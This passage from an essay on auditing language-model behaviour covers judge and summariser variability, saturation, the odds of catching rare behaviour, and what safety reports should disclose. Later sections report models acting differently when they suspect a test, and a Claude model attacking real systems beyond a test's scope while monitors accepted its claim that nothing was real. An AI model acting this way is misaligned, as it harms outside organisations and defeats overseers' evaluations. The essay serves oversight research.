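Pope and colleagues also had other judge models score the same hypotheses, and compared each judge's top fifth with Qwen3-Next's. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.176 to 0.667. For the edited model, it was 0.667 on BOLD, where the judges shared eight of their top ten hypotheses, and 0.35 on Persona, where they shared 14 of their top 27. It was lowest for the model trained to forget Harry Potter, where Qwen3-Next and GPT-5-nano shared three of their top ten BOLD hypotheses. Two random selections of ten from 50 would share two on average.

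(The overlaps for GPT-5-nano and Gemini are identical in all six comparisons for distillation and editing, although the two judges' other statistics differ. This may be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.)

Changing the judge affects a summary by changing which hypotheses reach the summariser. In a separate experiment on the edited model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, only nine of the 135 Persona hypotheses passed under the default settings, fewer than the 13 cited for ethical drift in the published table. The ethical drift theme might have survived on less support, but an auditor who had started with Gemini would have had much less reason to report it. Pope and colleagues conclude that their broad findings hold across judges while the exact selection of top hypotheses depends on the model, which seems fair. Themes built from borderline hypotheses are the most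 likely to change.

GPT-5 wrote and summarised the hypotheses throughout, so these comparisons don't show how another model would have summarised them. Martinez Montes and colleagues varied the models that built themes. All five of their combinations started from codes written by ChatGPT o3-mini, yet some left out interviews or returned themes without a clear structure. Experts scored only one of the five sets, so we can't tell from the scores whether the sets agreed. An auditor who runs several summarisers should publish every list, not only the best one.

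### Six analysts and one transcript

People don't produce identical lists either. Armstrong and colleagues (1997), in *The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, asked six researchers to identify themes in the same focus group transcript. The researchers agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently.

This makes low overlap between two lists harder to interpret, since the analysts may have noticed the same things but grouped them differently, which Braun and Clarke would not regard as an error. Armstrong and colleagues studied only one transcript and described the agreement in words, so we can't tell from their result whether a churn of 0.62 is better or worse than people would achieve.

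An auditor can check whether two lists of themes describe different behaviour or divide the same behaviour differently. A judge model applies the themes from both lists to the same outputs, and the auditor compares which outputs match each theme. Suppose 60 of 500 outputs match "assessment reframing" in one list, and 57 match either "rating scales" or "diagnostic labels" in the other, with 54 outputs in both groups. The overlap is 54 out of 63 distinct outputs, or 0.86, so the two teams have found nearly the same behaviour and divided it differently. If only ten outputs were in both groups, the themes would describe different behaviour despite their similar names.

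How outputs are grouped and named can still matter to a reader. One team might report "tolerates deception" as a separate theme, while another puts the same outputs under "less consistent answers". Both lists cover the behaviour, but a safety team would probably investigate it only if they read the first list.

### Why a repeated analysis drifts

Some variation is deliberate. Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Pope and colleagues sampled the audited models at a temperature of 1.0, which gives varied answers and so a better picture of what a model tends to do.

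An auditor might prefer to run the summariser at a temperature of zero, at which the model always picks its most likely token, but this doesn't guarantee identical results. Bagal and colleagues cite several 2025 studies in which hosted models gave different answers to repeated requests, even under settings that should have been deterministic. One cause is that computers round during long sums, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. That order may depend on how a server groups requests from different users. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

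A temperature of zero can also make a fragile summary look stable. The summariser may return the same list every time only because it receives the same input. A simple way to check is to shuffle the order of the hypotheses. If the themes change, the first list was one of several that the summariser could easily have written.

Fixed random seeds have similar limits. A seed is a number that starts the random process, and reusing it should repeat the result if the provider's system supports that. Jain and colleagues also put the seed in each prompt to label the run, so their six prompts were not identical. The difference was trivial, but a strict repetition would leave the label out of the prompt.

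Other changes come from the provider. A general name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to different versions over time, and a provider may update the model without telling users. Pope and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by using a dated version of GPT-5. Martinez Montes and colleagues recorded when they used each model, which helps, but they left the temperature at its default, which the provider can change.

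Providers also retire models, after which nobody can repeat the full analysis exactly. Models with openly available weights are safer because an auditor can keep a copy. The judge in the editing study, Qwen3-Next, is open, so other researchers could rescore the hypotheses years later. However, they could not regenerate the hypotheses with the same version of GPT-5 once OpenAI had withdrawn it.

When an audit is repeated every few months, a change in the summariser can look like a change in the audited model. Suppose the September summary mentions deception and the March summary doesn't, but the provider replaced the summariser in between. The auditor can run the September summariser on the March outputs. If deception appears in that summary too, the new summariser has probably either detected something the old one left out or reported something that isn't there, and someone should read the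 March outputs before concluding that the audited model has become more deceptive.

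## Deciding whether enough outputs have been examined

An analysis can return the same themes on every run and still miss a behaviour, because the outputs examined may not include any that show it. Qualitative researchers face a similar problem when they decide how many people to interview. They usually keep interviewing until they reach saturation, the point at which further data yield few or no new codes or themes.

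### How researchers measure saturation

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea of saturation in 1967 in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*. In grounded theory, researchers build a theory from their data instead of testing one they already hold. A category in the theory is saturated when "no additional data are being found" that would develop its properties. Glaser and Strauss were describing when a theory becomes stable, which is different from when new codes stop appearing.

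Researchers now use "saturation" more loosely. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, identify four approaches, two of which suit an audit. Inductive thematic saturation is reached when new data stop producing new codes, and a priori thematic saturation when the data contain enough examples of the codes the researcher chose beforehand. An auditor searching for unexpected changes needs the inductive kind, because a codebook can have plenty of examples for every entry and still omit an important behaviour.

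The best-known figures come from *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006), which analysed 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa and identified 114 themes. The first six interviews contained 70% of these themes, and the first twelve contained 92%. As *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* notes, the women were relatively similar and the research aims were narrow, so a more varied sample would probably need more interviews. A prompt bank that ranges from Wikipedia biographies to questions about power is much more varied than the sample in that study.

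The 92% is also a share of the themes found in those 60 interviews, and nobody knows how many themes a further 60 would have added. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, point out that any dataset measured this way reaches 100% by its last interview. They propose a measure that researchers can use while they are still collecting data:

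new information = new themes in the latest run / themes in the base

The base is the first few interviews, and a run is the next two or three. After each check, the run moves forward by one interview. The researcher stops when new information falls to a chosen threshold of either 5% or zero.

Suppose an auditor applies this to model outputs, reading them in batches of 100. The first four batches form the base and contain 20 themes. The next two form the run and add one new theme, so new information is 1/20, or 5%. This meets the looser threshold, so the auditor could stop after 600 outputs.

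However, 5% new information doesn't mean the auditor has found 95% of the themes. The denominator stays at 20, so if every second batch kept adding one new theme, each check would give 5%. After another 2,000 outputs, the list would have grown from 21 themes to 31, and the analysis would have counted as saturated throughout.

Guest and colleagues tested their method on three sets of 40 to 60 interviews by repeatedly resampling and shuffling them. At the 5% threshold, the median stopping point was between 6 and 12 interviews, by which time a researcher would have found only 62% to 83% of the codes in the full set. Waiting for a run with no new codes raised this to between 69% and 90%. (These figures may be slightly low, because the resampling could draw the same interview twice, and a repeated interview adds no codes.)

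Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles, 17 using real data and six using statistical models. The studies with real data generally reached saturation within 9 to 17 interviews. The number needed depends on whether saturation means few new codes or none. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* covers five studies of 30 to 70 interviews each. Researchers had found 90% of the codes within 15 to 23 interviews, but new ones kept appearing until the last interview or close to it.

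None of these numbers applies to model outputs. An interview may last an hour and cover a dozen questions that every participant answers, while an output is often a few paragraphs in response to one prompt. An auditor can use the same method but has to work out when to stop from the outputs being examined.

### Saturation of codes and of meaning

Finding a code for the first time takes less data than understanding it. Researchers call the first stage code saturation and the second meaning saturation. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, recommend nine interviews for saturation of themes and 24 for saturation of meaning.

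An auditor needs more examples to understand a behaviour than to identify it. One output that advises a user to hide an error is enough to create the code "excuses deception". To understand the behaviour, the auditor needs to know whether the model does this only when the lie protects someone, only when the user has already decided to lie, or only in fiction. That might take two dozen examples. If the behaviour appears in 1% of outputs, the auditor would have to collect about 2,400 outputs to find them.

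Braun and Clarke argued in 2021 that saturation doesn't fit interpretive analysis. Saturation assumes that the data contain a fixed set of themes for the researcher to find, whereas in reflexive analysis, rereading the same interviews could always produce another theme. On this view, researchers decide when to stop by judging whether the analysis is rich enough for its purpose, which they can't determine by counting new codes.

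*Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* takes a similar view and lists "Qualitative research requires saturation" among ten common misperceptions. It suggests that researchers instead consider information power, the idea that a sample can be smaller if it holds more information relevant to the question.

Defenders of saturation have made more modest claims for it. Wutich and colleagues accept that the guidance on sample sizes has gaps, but they attribute these to incomplete research and deny that the approach is "epistemologically flawed". *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) treats saturation only as a rule for when to stop revising a codebook. Its researchers stopped when they got through a full batch of transcripts without adding, merging or redefining any categories, and they explicitly did not claim that the data contained no further distinctions. *Open-ended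 interview questions and saturation* argues that researchers usually want the most important themes rather than all of them, so how often and how early people mention a theme may be a better guide than saturation.

For an audit, the objection seems right about interpretations such as "treats oversight as a negotiation", since no number of outputs would rule out a better reading. It is weaker for searches for specific behaviours. Once the behaviour is defined, whether a model ever advises users to hide errors is a matter of fact, and an auditor can reasonably ask how likely the search was to find it. The argument from importance applies less well to models, because people tend to mention what matters to them, whereas a model's most dangerous behaviour may be among its rarest.

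### When a language model does the coding

In *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, De Paoli and Mathis (2024) tried to measure saturation for a language model. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo identify the 15 most relevant themes in each interview, which they treated as initial codes. After each interview, the model compared its new codes with the existing list and added only those that expressed a new idea. They proposed dividing the number of unique codes by the total, where a lower value means more saturation.

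From 39 interviews with software engineers, the model produced 534 codes, 66 of them unique, so the ratio of unique to total codes was 0.12. From ten interviews with data science teachers, it produced 135 codes, 53 of them unique, for a ratio of 0.39. In both cases, the number of unique codes kept rising roughly linearly. De Paoli and Mathis still saw a form of saturation in the engineers' interviews, because the ratio fell quickly at first and had almost levelled off by interview 20.

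The ratio would also level off if new codes kept appearing at a steady rate. The engineers' first interview gave 11 codes, all new because it came first. If each of the other 38 had added the same number of new codes, about 1.4, the ratio would have been 0.18 after ten interviews, 0.14 after 20 and 0.12 after 39. The curve would flatten even though the last interview added as many new codes as the second. The ratio settles at roughly the share of codes that are still new, which here is about one in ten.

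De Paoli and Mathis offer a calculation that explains why new codes keep coming. If there are S possible codes, all equally likely, and the model has found 66 of them, the chance that 15 more codes include at least one new one is:

chance of a new code = 1 − (66 / S)^15

With 90 possible codes, the chance that a run turns up at least one new code is 99%. With 70, so that only four remain to be found, it is 59%. The remaining codes are probably rarer than the ones already found, which would lower the true chance and make a run without new codes weaker evidence that no codes are left.

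The ratio can show how repetitive a model's codes are and may help to compare two datasets coded in the same way, but it is a poor measure of quality. A model that returned the same 15 vague codes for each of the 39 interviews would score 15/585, or 0.03, which is much better than the real result. In later work, De Paoli has the model compare the interviews' code lists in pairs until one list remains, while recording which codes it merged and, if asked, why. An auditor could use this record to check whether codes are repeating or the model is merging things that differ.

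Coarse coding can produce early saturation. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a human coder and language models analysed responses from 99 people. One model stopped finding new codes after 15 to 20 participants, and another, which had extra background knowledge, stopped after 10 to 15. The human coder found the common codes within 20 to 30 participants, but needed all 99 for codes about how realistic a virtual reality simulation felt. The human had 11 detailed codes on that subject and the models had eight. The models may have stopped finding new codes because they were no longer making fine distinctions.

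Human coding can also appear saturated when it isn't. In *Big Meaning*, Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong (2025) had three people code two samples of Malaysian news articles about refugees. The samples were similar in total length, but one was chosen at random and the other by a program that aimed to include as many distinct ideas as possible. A common stopping rule requires at least ten documents, followed by three in a row that add nothing new. They applied it to codes that appeared at least three times. Both samples met the rule, but by that point the random one had yielded nine such codes and the other 22.

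Part of the apparent saturation came from how codes were counted. If each article contains a code at most once, a code that needs three appearances can't first appear in the last two articles, so the curve has to flatten there. Flanders and colleagues then counted each code only at its third appearance, as a researcher deciding when to stop would have to do, and the curves no longer levelled off. The rule was still met in both samples, but many new codes followed. The curves for broader themes did level off, much sooner in the program's selection than in the other sample.

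That selection method might help an auditor find more kinds of behaviour for the same amount of reading, since the chosen articles contained about twice as many distinct human codes per 1,000 characters as the random ones. The auditor would still need a random sample to measure how common each behaviour is.

### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

A flat curve means that new themes have become rare in the data, but a rare theme may be the one that matters. If a behaviour appears independently in a share p of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n outputs is:

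chance of seeing it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour appears in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 500 outputs is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. An auditor who read 500 outputs would probably miss it, even if the curve had flattened. A 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3,000 outputs. As a rule of thumb, the number needed for that chance is 3 divided by the proportion of outputs that show the behaviour.

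| How often the behaviour appears | Chance of seeing it in 500 outputs | Outputs for a 95% chance of one example | Outputs for a 95% chance of five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 300 | 910 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 3,000 | 9,150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 | 91,500 |

The last column is often more relevant, because an analyst who sees a behaviour once may dismiss it as an oddity. A widely used model may answer millions of prompts a day, so even a behaviour that appears in 1 of 10,000 outputs could affect many people.

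The formula assumes that every output is an independent chance to see the behaviour. If the behaviour depends on the prompt, an auditor needs more prompts, because more answers to the same ones won't help. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 triggers it every time. With 500 prompts and ten answers to each, the auditor has 5,000 outputs, but the chance of seeing the behaviour is 39%, the same as with one answer to each.

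An automated pipeline must also detect the behaviours that appear in the outputs it samples. In the study of the edited Llama model, GPT-5 read 20 outputs from each model in each of 200 groups of prompts, or 4,000 per model. A behaviour in 1 of 1,000 of the edited model's outputs would appear about four times, probably in four different groups. Each time, GPT-5 would have to pick it out from just one of that model's 20 outputs. The hypothesis would then be tested on 100 held-out outputs from the edited model, which would have only about a 10% chance of containing the behaviour. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline evaluates typical outputs and may miss rare failures.

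The Good-Turing estimate gives an auditor some idea of how much remains unseen. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea from Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. It uses the themes that have appeared exactly once:

share of theme occurrences that belong to unseen themes ≈ themes seen once / all theme occurrences

If many themes have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. Suppose the 21 themes from the earlier example occurred 300 times in the 600 outputs, and six of them occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next theme occurrence belongs to a new theme is 6/300, or 2%. The next 200 outputs should contain about 100 theme occurrences, so the auditor can expect about two new themes, even though the base-and-run method has already reached its 5% threshold.

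The 2% could represent one theme or many, and the formula doesn't measure how serious they are. Even an estimate of zero doesn't prove that nothing is missing, because a sample of 600 outputs would usually miss a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 10,000. The estimate also depends on keeping themes that appear only once. The clustering method that Kempf and colleagues used leaves isolated descriptions out of its clusters, so an auditor who counted only the final hypotheses would find few or no single occurrences and get an estimate that is too low. If a language model gives one behaviour several names, each name may appear only once, which would make the estimate too high.

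A direct check is to read a random sample of outputs and look for themes the list omits. Wang and colleagues did this for their survey themes, using 100 responses each on race, gender and sexual orientation. Most of the missing themes were rare, appearing in 1% to 10% of the sampled responses. Discrimination and racial privilege each appeared in 5% of the responses about race, and dating appeared in 9% of those about sexual orientation. These themes were missing because the list was limited to 32 per topic, which favoured common ones, so collecting more responses would not have helped. Learning 64 themes instead recovered many of them.

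If an auditor reads 100 random outputs and finds no behaviour missing from the summary, an omitted behaviour could still appear in up to about 3% of outputs (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

### What the prompts leave out

All these calculations describe behaviour on the prompts the auditor chose. The Harry Potter study shows how much that choice can matter. Pope and colleagues compared the original Llama 2 with the version trained to forget the books, using the same three prompt sets as before. The table shows averages over three runs.

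| Prompt set | Hypotheses written | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 135 | 0 |
| BOLD | 50 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.67 |

An auditor who used only the Persona prompts would have reported no detectable change, based on 135 tests. Reading more answers to those prompts might have made the auditor more confident without revealing the changes that appeared on BOLD. Many BOLD prompts are about people, and on these prompts as a whole the modified model more often left blanks, assigned people the wrong roles or invented vague stories. The differences were small, with an average AUC of 0.588 among the hypotheses that passed. Pope and colleagues think the differences appeared on BOLD because the training targeted names and facts from the books and affected other names and facts too.

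This case was fortunate because one of the three sets happened to fit the change. When none fits, the change can be missed. Both methods that Kempf and colleagues tested failed to detect that a model had been trained to assume that its user is a woman, so the researchers investigated whether the methods had overlooked the assumption or the outputs had not shown it. The model did make the assumption when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the training had worked. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 57 of the study's 1,000 real user prompts likely to reveal such an assumption.

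Kempf and colleagues then collected 200 answers from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Judge models classified less than 7% of answers from either the original or the fine-tuned model as assuming a female user. The original's rate was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. A larger test, with 513 prompts selected from nearly 20,000, gave the same result. The judges' ratings were inconsistent on this question, which may have hidden a small difference. Even so, more prompts of this kind would probably not have revealed the assumption, though prompts written specifically to test for it might have.

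Google DeepMind's diffing agent, which writes its own prompts and could have asked about wedding clothes, also missed the assumption. Google DeepMind attributes this more to the fine-tuned model than to the agent, because the training had also changed the length and formatting of answers, and those changes were easier to notice. This is reasonable, but a real update could also combine an obvious harmless change with a subtle important one. An auditor could instruct the agent to ignore differences found in earlier runs, though its prompts may still not reveal the important change.

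An auditor who suspects that a model makes a particular assumption can design prompts to test for it. To check whether the model assumes its users are women, for example, the auditor could ask for clothing advice in three versions, with the user described as a woman, as a man, or not at all. If the answers to the version without a description closely resemble those for the woman, the model is probably assuming a female user. Like any fixed test, this only works if someone thinks of it. A practical compromise is to combine a broad set of real user prompts with targeted sets for the behaviours that would do the most harm.

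Single prompts also miss behaviour that develops over a conversation. A model might refuse to help with a lie at first, then agree after the user has insisted three times. The pipeline by Pope and colleagues gives its judge only one prompt and one answer, and they suggest extending it to longer exchanges.

### When the model suspects a test

Even the right prompts may give misleading outputs if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Some recent models do say they suspect they are being tested, though this doesn't show that the suspicion changed their behaviour. An auditor could look for a change by comparing outputs with and without a stated suspicion. But if a model stated one in nearly every test, very few outputs would be left for comparison, and those might differ from the rest in other ways too.

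If suspicion of being tested affects a model's behaviour, a larger sample of test outputs won't correct the error. An auditor who found no deception in 30,000 test outputs would have good evidence that the model rarely deceives in tests, but much weaker evidence about how it treats ordinary users.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort a comparison between two models. Suppose a new model is no more honest than the old one but recognises tests more often and is more careful when it does. A summary would report that the new model "rejects deception more consistently". This theme could pass every test on held-out data, because those outputs come from the same kind of prompt. To check, the auditor could compare the models on prompts from real use, with the users' permission, and see whether the difference remains. Real prompts may look less like tests, but they will also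 lead to serious misbehaviour less often, so the auditor would need far more outputs to find it.

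## What an audit or safety report should disclose

A reader who sees only the final list of themes can't tell whether the auditor tested every theme, repeated the analysis and searched for rare behaviour, or just used a language model's first attempt. Developers already publish a good deal about how they audit their models, but they often omit the details a reader would need to judge a particular theme.

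### What developers publish now

Large developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model and what they found. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies heavily on an automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model questions the audited model, and a separate judge model scores its behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. The investigator can write the system prompt, invent the results of tool calls, and rewind a conversation to try something else.

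The investigators resemble Google DeepMind's diffing agents, except that people chose the dimensions beforehand, so the audit, like any fixed test, can miss a change that nobody anticipated. The audit also has only half as many scenarios as sessions, so it is less varied than the number of sessions implies.

For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used the audit alongside reports from pilot users, automated monitoring, and the model's behaviour during training. Anthropic's June 2026 system card included Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Such a review could catch contradictions or omissions, but it can't replace an outside review because models from the same family tend to share errors.

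Percentages from these audits are easy to misread. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that confusing wording and incomplete results leave the true prevalence unclear. Anthropic also gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The choice might have been to refuse a harmful request, or only to remark that the scenario looked artificial.

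Anthropic has measured this effect before. Its researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested and found modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). This result gives readers the direction and rough size of the effect, which the 43% alone doesn't.

A report should also give the number of transcripts behind each percentage. The gap between the 43% and the 36% would be far too large to be chance if each came from 2,300 transcripts, but with 100 transcripts each, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

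Some reports describe a test but leave out its results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google did this for Gemini 3 Pro, and that Anthropic's 150-page report on Claude Opus 4.5 still did it in several places. Both models date from late 2025, so practice may have improved since.

Claims that nothing changed are the hardest to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states in its executive summary that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". To rely on this, a reader would want to know what the audit searched for, what would have counted as new, and how common a property had to be for the audit to find it. The full card may well answer these questions, but it is long, and many people read only the summary.

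A simple count can be much more informative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic adds that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. Readers can calculate a 95% confidence interval from the count (about 11% to 35%) and can see from the test conditions that the rate may not apply to ordinary use.

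### Correcting a published finding

Reports also need enough detail for someone to correct them later. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. In a later assessment, Anthropic says this search missed a set of transcripts from test runs that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Its staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

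Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding known cases again is a useful check, but four is a small number. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

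Anthropic also withdrew its July interpretation that Claude had attacked real targets, apparently because it believed they were part of a simulation. That interpretation relied on the model's written reasoning. Researchers later edited the evidence in the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, then reran Claude Mythos 5 from several points. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that its own early claims about what Claude believed were too strong.

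When Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake. A judge model that reads only what an audited model wrote could make the same mistake when it labels outputs for a theme.

A thematic summary should separate what the model did, what it wrote and what the analyst infers from both. For example, "recommended hiding an error in 12 of 400 answers" is an observation, while "is more willing to deceive" is an inference that may need correcting even if the count is right. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that other people could check its interpretation. The transcript covers only one of the seven runs involved in the four incidents, the one Anthropic considered most worrying.

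Small corrections matter too, because other people may already have copied the original. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a dated changelog on its second page. Six days after publication, Anthropic used it to correct one test's token budget from one million to unlimited. A report on themes could use a changelog to record any theme that has been dropped or reworded.

### What outside reviewers can see

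Audit results can support much larger claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the company's alignment assessment to argue that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely, which is one step in its larger argument. A weakness in the audit would weaken that step, though the report also makes other arguments, such as that the models' covert abilities are limited.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

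Selected examples could mislead readers of a thematic summary. Suppose an audit finds 30 outputs that endorse deception, but the report prints only the three mildest because the others contain sensitive material. Readers would underestimate the problem, even though the count and quotations were accurate. The report could avoid this by describing how severe the withheld outputs were and how the auditor chose which ones to print.

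The terms of a review also affect how much readers can conclude from it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't know whether a developer with a veto has blocked others. A developer could address this by publishing how many reviews it has commissioned and explaining why any were never published.

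METR had more access in its later work, but more evidence was kept from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The first results included METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that might help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

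METR increasingly includes brief statements about redaction in its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it listed public and non-public evidence separately. Both practices would suit a thematic summary and take no more than a page each.

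Outside access is most valuable when the reviewers can disagree in public. Two METR reviews disagreed with Anthropic in ways that a reader of only Anthropic's documents would have missed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written after the reviewers had seen non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the next report that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

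### What existing guidelines require

The most relevant guide is *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and several other organisations. It explains how to find patterns in logs, the records of what an AI system read, wrote and did. The analyst defines the purpose, organises the logs, reads some of them, refines the question, builds a scanner, validates it and uses the results. A scanner can be anything from a text search to a judge model.

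Several of their recommendations apply directly to themes. People should check a sample of the outputs the scanner didn't flag to find what it misses. Subjective labels need several human raters, ideally ones who don't know the scanner's answers or what the researcher hopes to find. Researchers should validate the scanner again if they change its model. Conclusions should come from counts, with examples only as illustrations.

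Their worked example shows how easily reporting can go wrong even when the method is sensible. They wanted to know how often models had refused tasks in a cybersecurity test. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they used a language model instead. Its F1 score was 0.998, where 1 would mean that it found every refusal and raised no false alarms. But they identify this model as GPT-5 in one sentence and give the score for Sonnet 4 in the next. They also describe the validation set as both 400 samples and a quarter of the data, but a quarter of the 1,247 transcripts in their database would be about 312. These may be slips in writing up an illustration, but a reader can't tell which model the score is for or how much data was used to calculate it.

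Dubois and colleagues improved their definition of an indirect refusal after looking at the validation results, then compared the scanner with the same validation set again, so the second comparison was not an independent test. An auditor who rewrites a codebook entry in this way should report whether the final score came from new outputs.

The guide explains how to do an analysis, so it does not list what to publish. It also does not cover merging findings into themes. Dubois and colleagues leave open how large a validation sample should be and how much a scanner's results vary between runs.

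Qualitative researchers already have checklists for what to report. The best known in health research is COREQ, a 32-item checklist for interviews and focus groups that Tong, Sainsbury and Craig published in 2007. Its items include how many people coded the data, where the themes came from, whether the researchers reached saturation, and whether the quotations support the findings. SRQR, which O'Brien and colleagues published in 2014, has 21 items and covers a wider range of qualitative methods. Researchers who use it also report their own characteristics, funding and conflicts of interest, all of which matter when a developer audits its own model.

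An auditor could answer every question in either list and still omit most of what a reader needs. Both lists are designed for research in which people produce the data and the analysis, so they don't cover model versions, sampling settings, the summariser's instructions, or a judge model's error rate. Neither requires the researcher to repeat the analysis. Braun and Clarke have criticised COREQ for imposing assumptions that don't fit reflexive work, and have written their own guidelines for reporting that is consistent with the researcher's approach.

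Reviewers who combine many qualitative studies use GRADE-CERQual to state how much confidence each finding deserves, from high to very low. They consider the studies' methods, how well the data fit the finding, how much data there is, and how relevant it is to the question. GRADE-CERQual doesn't suit a single audit as it stands, but rating each finding separately is a good idea because a summary can contain both well-tested and weak themes.

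The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly addresses disclosure. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling prevents developers from choosing only flattering examples. But a behaviour that appears in 3.4% of outputs would show up in a sample of five only about 16% of the time. The public may see only a summary of the report.

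### A graded standard

None of these documents specifies how much evidence a theme needs before it appears in a report. The right amount depends on how readers will use the report. A developer's own researchers may want every suspicion, while someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know which suspicions survived testing. Under the standard proposed here, the auditor assigns each theme one of three grades. Nobody has tried this standard in practice, and some of its numbers are judgement calls.

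Every grade requires some basic records:

- the exact versions of both audited models, the summariser and each judge, with the dates of use
- the prompts, or a description and a random sample if the full set has to stay private
- the sampling settings, any limit on the length of answers, and the instructions given to the summariser and judges
- the number of hypotheses written, tested and passed, and the patterns that the summariser left out
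- who carried out the analysis, who paid for it and what they expected to find

The table shows what each grade adds.

| | Lead for further testing | Reported finding | Evidence for a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it supports | A decision to investigate | A claim about these models on these prompts | A claim about how the model is likely to behave in use |
| Wording | Marked as untested | Single claims, each with a direction and a codebook entry | The same, plus the result that would change the decision, fixed in advance |
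| Evidence | Links to the hypotheses and their scores | Counts for both models on new outputs, with confidence intervals | Counts on prompts from real use and on prompts designed to contradict the claim |
| Human check | One person reads the cited outputs | Two people label a random sample from each model, without knowing which model wrote what | Someone independent of the developer repeats the labelling |
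| Repetition | The number of runs | At least five full runs, with every list of themes | A second team starts from the raw outputs and uses another summariser |
| Coverage | The kinds of prompt used | The lowest frequency that the sample would probably reveal | The success rate on planted changes of a realistic size |
| Failures | Leads that the auditor dropped after reading the outputs | Claims that failed their test | Any other tests the developer ran, whatever they showed |
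| Outside access | None needed | Labels and outputs, apart from sensitive ones | Everything, for at least one independent reviewer |

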